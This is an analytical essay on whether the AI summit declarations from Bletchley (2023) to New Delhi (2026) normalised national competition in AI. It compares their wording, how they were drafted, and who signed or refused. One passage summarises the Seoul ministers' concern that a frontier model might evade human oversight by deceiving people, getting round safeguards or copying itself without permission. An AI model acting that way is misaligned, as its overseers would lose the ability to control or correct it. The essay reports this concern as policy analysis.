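# Did the AI summit declarations normalise national competition in AI?

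## What are the AI summits, and what would it mean for them to normalise competition?

Since November 2023, governments have held international AI summits at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each one, a group of governments endorsed a joint text, usually called a declaration, on the risks and benefits of AI and how countries should cooperate on it. These texts are not legally binding. The first summit covered the safety of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. Later hosts widened the agenda to jobs, energy, investment and access for poorer countries. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

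In the UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to deal with such risks together. Fifteen months later, in Paris, several of the same governments talked mostly about leadership. US Vice President JD Vance said his country was committed to keeping its lead. President Emmanuel Macron promoted France as Europe's AI leader, and his government announced more than €109 billion in investment. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, launched a €200 billion AI initiative with the remark that "global leadership is still up for grabs". In *France's AI Action Summit*, written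 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Laura Caroli concluded that AI had increasingly become a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason to cooperate.

Some of the competition began before the summits, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, traces the aim of making the UK "a global AI superpower" to a 2021 government strategy. In the same year, a US national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged Americans to win the global race. The question is therefore whether the declarations made existing competition more respectable, made it easier to limit, or had little effect on it.

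### The four summits

| Date | Host | Official title | Text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU |
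| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 in early reports, 61 later |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | 88 in early reports, 92 on the published list |

The Seoul figures come from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Counts for the two later summits depend on the date and on whether they include regional blocs and international organisations. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries, while CSIS later reported 61 countries and regional blocs. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international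 organisations had signed the New Delhi text when it came out. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

Much of the rise from 29 endorsers to 92 reflects a longer guest list and a broader, less demanding subject, so it is not a measure of growing commitment. The British hosts kept the first summit to about 100 people, whereas France received more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The rise also does not show that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign in Paris.

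### How governments make a declaration

The host chooses the subject and the guests. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, opened formal engagement in early September 2023, and two representatives of the prime minister began talks with other countries and leading AI developers. The UK government's introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), limited the main agenda to misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It left bias, misinformation and job losses to other forums. Officials had settled the agreement's wording before the delegates met, since the government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), announced it on the first of the summit's two days.

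On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told the Council, where the member governments sit, that it meant to endorse the Paris texts as a "non-binding instrument", and on 2 December the Council authorised it to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and sent comments. The Commission submitted a final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). All delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. Italy added a statement, included in the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), saying it would decide later whether to join one initiative, a platform for public interest AI, because it did not have enough detail.

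The Indian text went through the same procedure. EU delegations received a revised draft on 10 February 2026, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The version of 13 February, in the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026), still had placeholder letters in place of the endorsing countries' names. The body of the published declaration, which leaders signed in New Delhi, differs from these drafts only in spelling and grammar.

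A declaration shows what officials from many governments could accept days or weeks before a summit, while the speeches show what each government wanted its own public to hear. The release of a national AI plan in the same week as a declaration is weak evidence of a link between them, because governments prepare both well ahead and a summit is a convenient time to announce them.

A government that ignores a declaration it has endorsed breaks no law, and the summit series has no permanent secretariat to check compliance. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described an "improvised sequence of summits" that depends on each host's ability to organise quickly and extract promises. They saw the lack of formal structure as partly a strength, because governments kept meeting without first having to agree on an institution. After the New Delhi summit,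 the Atlantic Council's DFRLab was more critical. In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), it argued that a declaration is "only as good as its follow-through" and that the Indian summit had created no means of enforcement.

### The limit to civil uses

The summits deal with civil AI, but only the Paris text makes this explicit. A footnote, already present in the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), restricts the text to "civil applications and use of AI only" and describes this as the approach of earlier summits. The Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts contain no such clause, so for them the limit rests on practice and on what the texts omit. At Seoul, ministers came close to stating it when they accepted a role in managing risks from "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which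 excludes models that an army or intelligence service builds for its own use.

Governments discuss military AI at a separate series of meetings on "responsible AI in the military domain". At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding set of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not, according to the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* in The Straits Times.

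A government can therefore endorse every AI summit text and build military AI as fast as possible without contradicting what it signed. Civil and military AI overlap, since a cyber command may also use a general-purpose model that writes commercial software. But anyone who accuses the signatories of hypocrisy has to base the charge on their civil and commercial policy.

### Racing and normalising

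Racing means national policy that aims to develop or acquire advanced AI sooner than rivals, and that treats speed or a lead as a goal. The American commission's call to win the global race qualifies. A grant that helps hospitals adopt AI does not, whatever its size, unless the government's purpose is to get ahead of someone. France's €109 billion is harder to classify. The money might serve ordinary industrial policy, but Macron's talk of leadership makes it meet the definition. The definition covers only governments. Companies race too, and a state may help them, but a company's haste does not by itself show that its government is racing.

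To normalise a practice is to make it look ordinary and acceptable, so that it does less harm to a government's reputation. To say that the declarations normalised competition is therefore to make a causal claim. Racing must have done some harm to a government's reputation to begin with, that harm must have lessened, and the declarations must have contributed to the change. The release of better models, a change of government in Washington or fear of China could each have reduced the harm without any summit.

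At Bletchley, the signatories agreed to study the risks, build policies that might differ from country to country and "as appropriate act". They did not promise to refrain from racing or to slow down, and they endorsed "pro-innovation" regulation in the same document. None of the four summits produced a text praising national competition. If the declarations normalised racing, they did so by association, because a government that was racing could appear alongside more careful ones.

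This suspicion draws on an older complaint about arms control, that it managed arms races without ending them. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles. They did not limit the number of warheads a missile could carry, and both went on to fit many of their missiles with several. Critics objected that the competition had moved to whatever the agreement left uncounted, while the signing ceremony reassured the public. Defenders answered that the talks built habits of contact and verification that the two powers drew on when they later made real cuts, as in the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of land-based missiles. The AI declarations cannot manage a race as SALT did, because they do not count or cap anything. But they raise the same worry about false reassurance and the same hope that limits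 will follow talks. Governments also face the same bind that both sides of the SALT argument recognised. At the Spanish meeting on military AI, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called it a "prisoner's dilemma": governments want responsible restrictions, but none wants to hold back if its adversaries do not.

### Three accounts of what the declarations did

The *cover account* is that declarations made racing easier by letting states look cooperative. It requires an audience, at home or abroad, that worries about AI and would think worse of a government for racing. Signing shows that audience some concern, which softens criticism and lets the government race sooner, harder or with less apology. Some of the disappointment with the Paris summit is consistent with this account. CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries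 not to sign because the statement was vague and unambitious. That advice makes most sense if a weak text does some harm. But objecting that a text is too vague is not the same as claiming that it speeds up a race, as the cover account does.

The *channel account* is that declarations created forums, evidence and promises that can lead to later constraints. Velasco and colleagues make the fullest case for it. They credit the first two summits with an international scientific report on AI safety, the founding of national safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) and voluntary safety commitments from leading developers. In their best example, states at the Seoul summit got companies to promise risk management frameworks in time for the Paris summit, so one meeting set a deadline for the next. Their memo deserves somewhat less weight because they wrote it before the Paris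 summit and drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier ones. CSIS found after Paris that many of the companies had kept their promise, though none presented its framework at the summit.

The *symptom account* holds that the declarations changed little and only recorded policies that states had already chosen. On this view, governments warned of catastrophe in 2023 because ChatGPT had alarmed them, and spoke of growth in 2025 because their priorities had changed. The account naturally starts with the British and American ambitions of 2021, which no declaration can have caused because the first came two years later. But the declarations may still have mattered, because a text can make an existing policy easier to pursue.

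Each account leads one to expect a different record.

| | If the cover account is right | If the channel account is right | If the symptom account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Warm about cooperation, empty on duties, silent on national strategy | More specific from one summit to the next, with tasks and dates | Shifts with the priorities of the host and the major powers |
| Who signs | The keenest racers, who have most to gain from looking careful | The states that have frontier developers, and they stay in | Whoever finds the text costless; others refuse |
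| Order of events | Racing grows after signature, and leaders cite the summits in its defence | Summit promises come before new institutions, reports and company practice | Race policies come first and continue at their own pace |
| Later rules | Few, with the summits as an excuse for delay | Lawmakers take up the summits' definitions, evidence or promises | Rules appear only where domestic politics already favoured them |

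The wording of a declaration will not by itself show whether the cover or the symptom account is right, because an empty text fits both equally well. The order of events is better evidence, and so is the behaviour of states that decline to sign, because a government that races openly without the declaration evidently did not need it as cover. Different accounts can also hold for different countries at once. A middle power with an anxious public may want cover that a superpower does not need, and a forum that gives cover to some competing countries may still produce a useful scientific report.

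The United States refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the administration might be open to voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules, which would fit the channel account. On the cover account, a leading competitor signed to gain some goodwill. A sceptic of both would answer that India had asked for nothing that Washington opposed. The endorsement is consistent with all three interpretations, so choosing between them depends on the reasons American officials gave and on what they did next.

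## How did the wording change from Bletchley to New Delhi?

The Bletchley Declaration is mostly about risk, a word that does not appear in the New Delhi declaration. The use of "innovation" rose far less than the use of "risk" fell, and none of the declarations use the word "competition". After the Paris summit, DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the new stress on competition and economic growth as a significant change from earlier policymaking, which had focused on safety. That description fits the speeches better than the wording of the declarations.

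### A count of six words

The table below shows how often seven words appear in each declaration, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets. "Voluntary" is included because it appears so often in the New Delhi declaration. The counts leave out titles, headings, paragraph numbers, footnotes and lists of signatories. They include plurals, compounds such as "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", and names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not related adjectives such as "safe" or "innovative".

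The AI Seoul Summit has two rows, one for its *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), excluding the annex, and one for its *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Bletchley wording comes from the UK government, the Paris wording from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi wording from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

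| Text | Words (about) | risk | safety | innovation | investment | sovereignty | competition | voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) | 2 (1.8) | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 680 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.7) | 3 (4.4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 1,770 | 22 (12.4) | 20 (11.3) | 7 (4.0) | 1 (0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 795 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) | 3 (3.8) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) |
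| New Delhi, 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 3 (3.4) | 0 | 1 (1.1) | 0 | 10 (11.2) |

"Innovation" appeared twice in the Bletchley text and three times in the Seoul leaders' text. The count was still three in New Delhi, or four including a section heading. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, "risk" and "safety" together fell by about 26 uses per 1,000 words, while "innovation" rose by fewer than two. That rise is too small for innovation language to have replaced risk language, so the main change, judging by these six words alone, was a decline in risk language.

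The counts are too small to support fine distinctions. In the shorter texts, one extra use of a word raises its rate by more than one per 1,000 words, so the differences in "innovation" after Bletchley are not meaningful. The decline in "risk" and "safety" was also uneven. The Seoul leaders used "risk" four times, but their ministers used it 22 times the next day, close to the Bletchley rate. "Safety" remained common until Paris. The Seoul leaders used it slightly more often per 1,000 words than the Bletchley signatories, but three of their eight uses are in names. Excluding names, the rate fell from 9.7 at Bletchley to 7.3 in the Seoul leaders' text.

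"Access" does not occur in the Bletchley declaration but occurs six times in the New Delhi one, which also refers to "adoption" of AI five times. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, noted that the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety", and described its core promise as growth and diffusion. The wording supports "diffusion" better than "growth", a word that occurs twice in the Bletchley text and once in the New Delhi one.

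The word most relevant to the question of racing may be "frontier". It occurs eight times in the Bletchley text, twice in the Seoul leaders' text and 13 times in the Seoul ministers' statement. It does not appear in the texts that governments signed in Paris and New Delhi, which do not mention the class of models over which the leading countries compete hardest.

### The warning about catastrophic harm

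The Bletchley signatories said that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning a system that acts against its makers' wishes and can't easily be corrected. These risks arose partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. The signatories said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and then warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They gave no probability or date. They traced the harm to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models", and the sentence does not mention companies or governments as a cause.

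In the next sentence the signatories gave two reasons for urgency: the rapid and uncertain pace of change in AI, and "the acceleration of investment in technology". That is the declaration's only use of "investment", and the closest any of the summit texts comes to describing speed itself as a problem. The signatories warned of catastrophe, but what they called "especially urgent" was a better understanding of the risks and of the actions that might address them. That was a modest response, though not an evasive one in November 2023, when few governments employed anyone who could test a frontier model.

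Six months later, the ministers at Seoul replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and were much more precise. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risk would be severe without measures to reduce it, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. We would expect a task with a target date if the channel account is right, although China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, was not among the 27 countries that backed this one.

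The Paris statement does not mention thresholds, severe risks or weapons. It uses the word "safety" four times, although some press coverage claimed that it never mentions safety. One use is in a list of topics for "global reflection", and another is in "Trust and Safety", a phrase technology companies commonly use for their work against abuse and harmful content. The other two are in a sentence that praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The signatories also listed "safe" as one of seven adjectives in their second priority, but none of these mentions gives anyone a new task. The word "risks" occurs once, in reference to "information integrity", which covers misinformation, a subject the British hosts had left to other forums in 2023.

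*The Paris Summit*, from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, makes the complaint more accurately. It says the declaration included "no substantial commitments to AI safety", even though the final International AI Safety Report had just come out. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, says discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", and that organisations used hotels around the city to present their work on security threats. RUSI was describing the summit, but its judgement fits the declaration almost as well.

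Some of this change is visible in the drafts. MLex, a news service on regulation, saw an early version in which governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final text they only "note" those commitments. MLex also reported that the text no longer mentioned the work of the network of safety institutes. The weaker verb was already in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February 2025, so the change came before the summit opened. It may reflect reported American demands or the French hosts' own priorities. In the circulated version, the signatories also claimed to have "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", whereas in the final text they take note of discussions elsewhere.

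Critics had already noticed the gap in a draft. Transformer's *Leaked* (2025), which printed the draft of 30 January, pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected human-level AI by 2027 and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the draft contained "absolutely nothing about the global security risks posed by superintelligent AI systems". His criticism also applies to the final version. However, the signatories left one way to address such risks by reaffirming their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel under the United Nations.

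One sentence of the Bletchley warning seems to reappear in altered form in the New Delhi declaration. The 2023 signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks and of actions to address them" was "especially urgent". The 2026 signatories wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Whether or not the Indian drafters worked from the older sentence, every difference makes the newer wording weaker. It refers to "security aspects" instead of risks, omits actions to address them, and describes the work as still important rather than especially urgent.

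An AFP report, published in Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described the declaration as cautious about safety risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens. The declaration names none of these risks. This gives the cover account a little support, because a reader of the report would credit the governments with concerns they had not written into the declaration.

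### From "pro-innovation" to "industrial recovery"

The first declaration, signed at Bletchley, endorsed pro-innovation regulation, but only weakly. Its signatories recognised that governments should consider how important it is to regulate AI in a "pro-innovation and proportionate" way. The term "pro-innovation" came from the host, the British government, which had published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* in March 2023, eight months before the declaration.

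The rest of the sentence slightly favours speed. It calls for an approach that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks", and a government can take a risk into account and then accept it. The signatories added in the next sentence that countries might classify risks where appropriate, which suited the European Union, then negotiating an AI Act built on classes of risk. British and European officials could both say that the declaration supported their approach. The first of these sentences also suits a government trying to get ahead of a rival, since light regulation is one way to do that, but it would suit a government that only wanted cheap software for its hospitals too.

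At Seoul, innovation went from being an adjective to being a goal. The leaders called "AI safety, innovation, and inclusivity" "inter-related goals", and all three uses of "innovation" in their declaration are in that phrase. They therefore gave innovation a higher status without explaining what it involved. They also stopped treating safety separately, whereas the Bletchley signatories had set out AI's opportunities and then written that "alongside" them AI also posed significant risks. The Seoul leaders wrote about their three goals as though a government would never have to choose between them.

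An annex on safety science goes further and describes safety as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation", which makes safety a means to innovation. Giving safety a lower rank in the text did not prevent useful work, at least in 2024. The annex uses the word "safety" 14 times in its body and contains some of the most practical plans for cooperation in the series. The leaders proposed to share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and build tests together.

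The ministers' statement the next day was precise about severe risks, but it also gave the clearest support for state spending of any of the declarations. It described the job of governments as "not only to prioritize financial investment", research and training for AI innovation, but also to think about laws and institutions. The words "not only" present the investment as settled and governance as an addition. Elsewhere the statement declared the ministers "committed to supporting and promoting advancements in AI technologies". It could be quoted as easily to defend a subsidy as to ask for safety thresholds.

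In Paris, innovation became one of six priorities. The signatories wanted to make it "thrive" by creating the right conditions and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". This probably means that innovation should drive the recovery, which is how it reads in the copy on Digital Watch, a digital policy website, where a comma follows "concentration". The copies from the Council and the Canadian prime minister lack the comma, so their literal meaning is that governments should avoid market concentration, which drives the recovery.

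"Recovery" implies that industry has lost ground. Together with the wish to avoid concentration and the preference for open models, it reads like a programme for countries whose companies are behind, so this clause is the closest the Paris signatories came to the language of catching up. They did not say whose industry should recover, though, or at whose expense. The change on "investment" is clearer. The Bletchley Declaration cites accelerating investment as a reason for concern, while the Paris signatories wanted to "foster investments" in sustainable AI systems. The word is counted once in each text, so counts alone would miss this change.

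Two of the three uses of "innovation" in the New Delhi declaration refer to local needs ("locally relevant innovation" and "local innovation"). The third is in the passage on security, where the signatories supported "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Most of the declaration concerns affordable computing, skills, and spreading useful applications to countries that lack them. This is hard to describe as the language of a race, because a government that wants to stay ahead has little reason to help other countries adopt the technology, unless it hopes to sell it to them.

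There is a reasonable case that the change of subject was an improvement. An analysis published by eTrade for all, a UN-backed partnership on digital trade for developing countries, welcomed the end of Bletchley's focus on risk as a rebalancing. It granted that the Paris statement was modest but argued that the summit had brought clarity to the debate. Most of the later signatories have no frontier developer, and their officials may reasonably care more about electricity and training than about a model abroad that evades its operators. But this case does not explain the deletion of Bletchley's warning about risk. In the same text as that warning, the Bletchley signatories had already welcomed policies to help developing countries build capacity and had noted the importance of bridging the digital divide. A later declaration could have given more space to poorer countries' concerns and still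 kept some of the material on risk.

### "National circumstances", sovereignty and "voluntary"

The Bletchley Declaration twice defers to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", first on how a country classifies risks and then, much more broadly, on how it ensures safety. Countries were to build "respective risk-based policies", "while recognising our approaches may differ" on those grounds. The declaration also uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

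Clauses like these are ordinary in diplomacy, and a text without them would hardly have won the agreement of the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the European Union. The 2015 Paris climate agreement also allows for national circumstances, but there the phrase qualifies duties that every party shares, including the duty to submit a national plan and renew it. The Bletchley declaration sets no common minimum for the phrase to qualify. It also does not define "circumstances", so a government could count a fast-moving rival among them. Nothing in the text suggests that the drafters intended this.

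The Paris signatories put national discretion into their first paragraph, as the principle that "countries must have ownership of their transition strategies". They did not use the word "sovereignty", so a word count would not pick up the idea. The New Delhi signatories did use it, promising to foster, "while respecting national sovereignty", a shared understanding of how AI could serve humanity. A shared understanding does not threaten anybody's sovereignty, so the clause makes more sense as a signal that governments should not treat the text as a first step towards international authority over AI. That signal would have suited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who repeated in New Delhi that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, as Brookings reported. Many other governments, including India's and China's, would not have objected to it either.

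"National circumstances" are a reason countries with a common task might approach it differently, whereas "national sovereignty" is a right against interference that a government can invoke without having accepted any task. Sovereignty here does not mean "sovereign AI", the policy of owning one's own models and computers, which the declaration does not address.

"Voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi declaration, about as often per 1,000 words as "safety" did in the Bletchley declaration. The full phrase "voluntary and non-binding" occurs three times, describing a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of tools called the Trusted AI Commons, and guidelines and principles in general. The Commons also has a "voluntary guidance note". Even without these labels, none of these would be mistaken for a legal obligation. The declaration refers only once to what AI companies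 should do, where governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

The earlier declarations were no more binding, and the Bletchley and Seoul signatories never used the word. So the legal position stayed the same while the number of disclaimers grew. Even an unenforceable promise can embarrass a government that breaks it, and critics can more easily hold a minister to having "resolved" to cooperate on frontier risks than to having taken note of a voluntary playbook.

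The verbs changed in the same direction. At Bletchley the signatories wrote "we resolve" four times: to work together on safe AI, to intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, to support a research network and to keep talking. The New Delhi signatories do not resolve to do anything. Six times they "take note" of an initiative, an expression that in the UN General Assembly means neither approval nor disapproval. However, the New Delhi declaration names particular platforms and guides, while the Bletchley text had only a general agenda. The signatories thus committed less firmly to more specific things, which matches only half of what the channel account predicts.

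### Did any of the texts endorse national advantage?

None of the declarations endorsed national competition in AI. The words "competition", "competitiveness", "race", "rival" and "leadership" do not appear in them. The closest they came to an endorsement was the Seoul ministers' assumption that governments will prioritise investment and the Paris priority on industrial recovery. In both cases the signatories wrote about benefits they could all share. The Seoul ministers, for example, wanted to maximise the benefits of AI "for our economies and societies", where "our" refers to 27 countries and the EU.

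The texts leave room for states to race each other on AI. A government could cite Bletchley to justify regulating its developers lightly, or Seoul to justify subsidising them. It could have done either without the declarations, because international law lets states do what no rule forbids, and no rule forbade these policies. If the clauses had any effect, it was on how others saw such policies.

What the declarations left out may have mattered more than what they permitted. None calls on governments to consider whether their own haste makes other countries less careful, or to reconcile their national AI strategies with the risks they have acknowledged. The Bletchley remark about accelerating investment hinted at this issue, but no later declaration takes it up.

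The direction of the change is still a problem for the cover account. A government that wants to reassure an anxious public gains most from a document that takes the danger seriously, and Bletchley served that purpose best of the four. The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing a government could quote to someone who fears a catastrophe. A defender of the account can reply that by 2026 governments no longer needed reassuring words, because the earlier texts had already made racing look ordinary. That reply needs evidence from outside the declarations, since governments that had lost interest in the danger would also have left it out.

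## Who signed, who refused, and why?

Of the five summit texts, only the first, from Bletchley, and the last, from New Delhi, have been endorsed by both the United States and China. Each of the three in between lacked the endorsement of one of these two leading AI powers. The New Delhi text contains no warning, while the Bletchley text contains the gravest of the series.

| Text | China | United States | United Kingdom |
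|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed (host) |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Absent | Endorsed | Endorsed (co-chair) |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Absent | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Endorsed | Refused | Refused |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The last row is based on The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), which names all three among the endorsers. Both governments that refused to sign in Paris had taken office since the Seoul summit. Labour won the British election of July 2024, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Comparing Seoul with Paris therefore partly means comparing different politicians. Paris and New Delhi are easier to compare, because Trump and Labour were in power for both.

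### China's record

China may be missing from the Seoul leaders' declaration because of the guest list rather than any objection to the text. The leaders' session was small, and CSIS described the declaration's 11 signatories as mostly Western. The guest list is a weaker explanation for China's absence from the ministers' statement, which 27 countries backed, many of them outside the West. In that statement, ministers planned to define thresholds for severe risk, and Beijing may have been unwilling to take on such a specific task. It may also have disliked joining a text that grew out of a meeting of American allies. Its reasons are unclear, so its absence is weak evidence either way.

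China's signature in Paris surprised some observers, Hallam (2025) reported in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* for the German broadcaster DW. The text makes it less surprising. The signatories favoured open models, wider access and a role for the United Nations, and they set no thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a powerful open model for free the month before. The American refusal then made China's signature more valuable, since news reports could contrast a cooperative China with an uncooperative United States. The cover account describes this kind of benefit. But Beijing could not have counted on it when the drafts were circulating, and a benefit to its image does not show that it raced any harder afterwards.

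### The bargaining over the Paris text

The draft statement that Transformer published was dated 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump's inauguration. Transformer doubted that the new administration would sign a statement so full of "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's safety institute, objected instead that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. He thought signing something similar would not be in the administration's interests, and that if the US declined, Britain "should strongly consider also declining".

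Three accounts of what the Americans wanted have since appeared, and they don't quite match.

- In his commentary for RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was in Paris, wrote that The Times had reported three American conditions on the first day of the summit. The statement was not to mention existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparable), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.
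- The Times's own story on the refusal, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, has the United States pushing to remove phrases about AI that is "inclusive" and "sustainable", and about "taking into account international frameworks". It does not mention existential risk.
- CSIS wrote that the Americans "reportedly chafed" at the stress on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

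All three accounts include the environment and some form of objection to international bodies, and two include inclusivity. None names an American official as its source, and all three may come from the same few conversations. Only Ó hÉigeartaigh's second-hand account includes the condition about existential risk, which remains unconfirmed.

Even if the United States did demand that the text leave out existential risk, the demand probably did not shape it. The draft of 30 January already omitted the subject, and Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

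They did not give way on the other points. The references to the UN, the environment and inclusive AI were in the version that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, and they remained in the final statement. France may have preferred keeping this language to gaining the signature. It may also have had little room to change the text, because EU delegations had approved it by 6 February and a serious change would have meant going back to them. Which explanation is right depends on when Washington made its demands, which is unclear from the three accounts.

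### What Vance argued

JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

He argued that AI was one of the most promising technologies in generations and that restricting it now would forfeit a great deal. He said the companies asking most insistently for safety rules were often those that already led the market, and that governments should ask whom such rules would benefit. The future of AI, he said, would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He welcomed other countries to join in, provided that international rules fostered the technology rather than stifled it, and said they should buy American.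 He compared cheap systems from authoritarian states to subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which he said had left their buyers dependent on a foreign master.

The point about incumbents has some force against rules that every start-up must follow, but much less against rules for only the few largest developers, whose models were the subject of the Bletchley summit. A bigger problem is that Vance assumed restraint would be one-sided when he warned of what would happen if "we" chose "to hold ourselves back". He did not discuss an agreement under which rivals would hold back as well, although that is the main thing an advocate of limits would want from a summit. He might have answered that authoritarian governments would cheat, since he told his audience that partnering with them never pays off in the long term. But that warning was about using them as suppliers of products such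 as cameras, which is different from signing a treaty with inspections.

Vance never mentioned the declaration in his speech, yet Hallam's article explains the US refusal to sign by quoting the speech as if it were a list of objections to the text. Most of the quotations fit the declaration badly. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, but the declaration contains neither and regulates nobody. Much like the signatories, he wanted AI to help workers and did not want a few giant companies to dominate it. They did disagree over energy. Vance complained that friendly countries were driving reliable power off their grids, while the signatories welcomed an observatory to study AI's energy use. His attack on "ideological bias" also makes the reports that Washington disliked the language of diversity more plausible.

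Near the end of his speech, Vance conceded that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window", adding that "focus matters". In *Emergency blog post*, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, called this in some respects a stronger statement than the leaked draft, because Vance had at least acknowledged that there was something to worry about. That is a generous reading of one sentence, since most of the speech played down safety. The Paris statement itself contains no promise to make frontier AI safe, so the United States did not reject such a promise by refusing to sign.

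### Britain's complaint that the text was too weak

Britain gave the opposite reason for not signing. The prime minister's spokesman said that the government agreed with much of the declaration but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit the same day, so it evidently did not object to the environmental language that reportedly bothered the Americans. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported that Downing Street also denied that its decision had anything to do with the American one.

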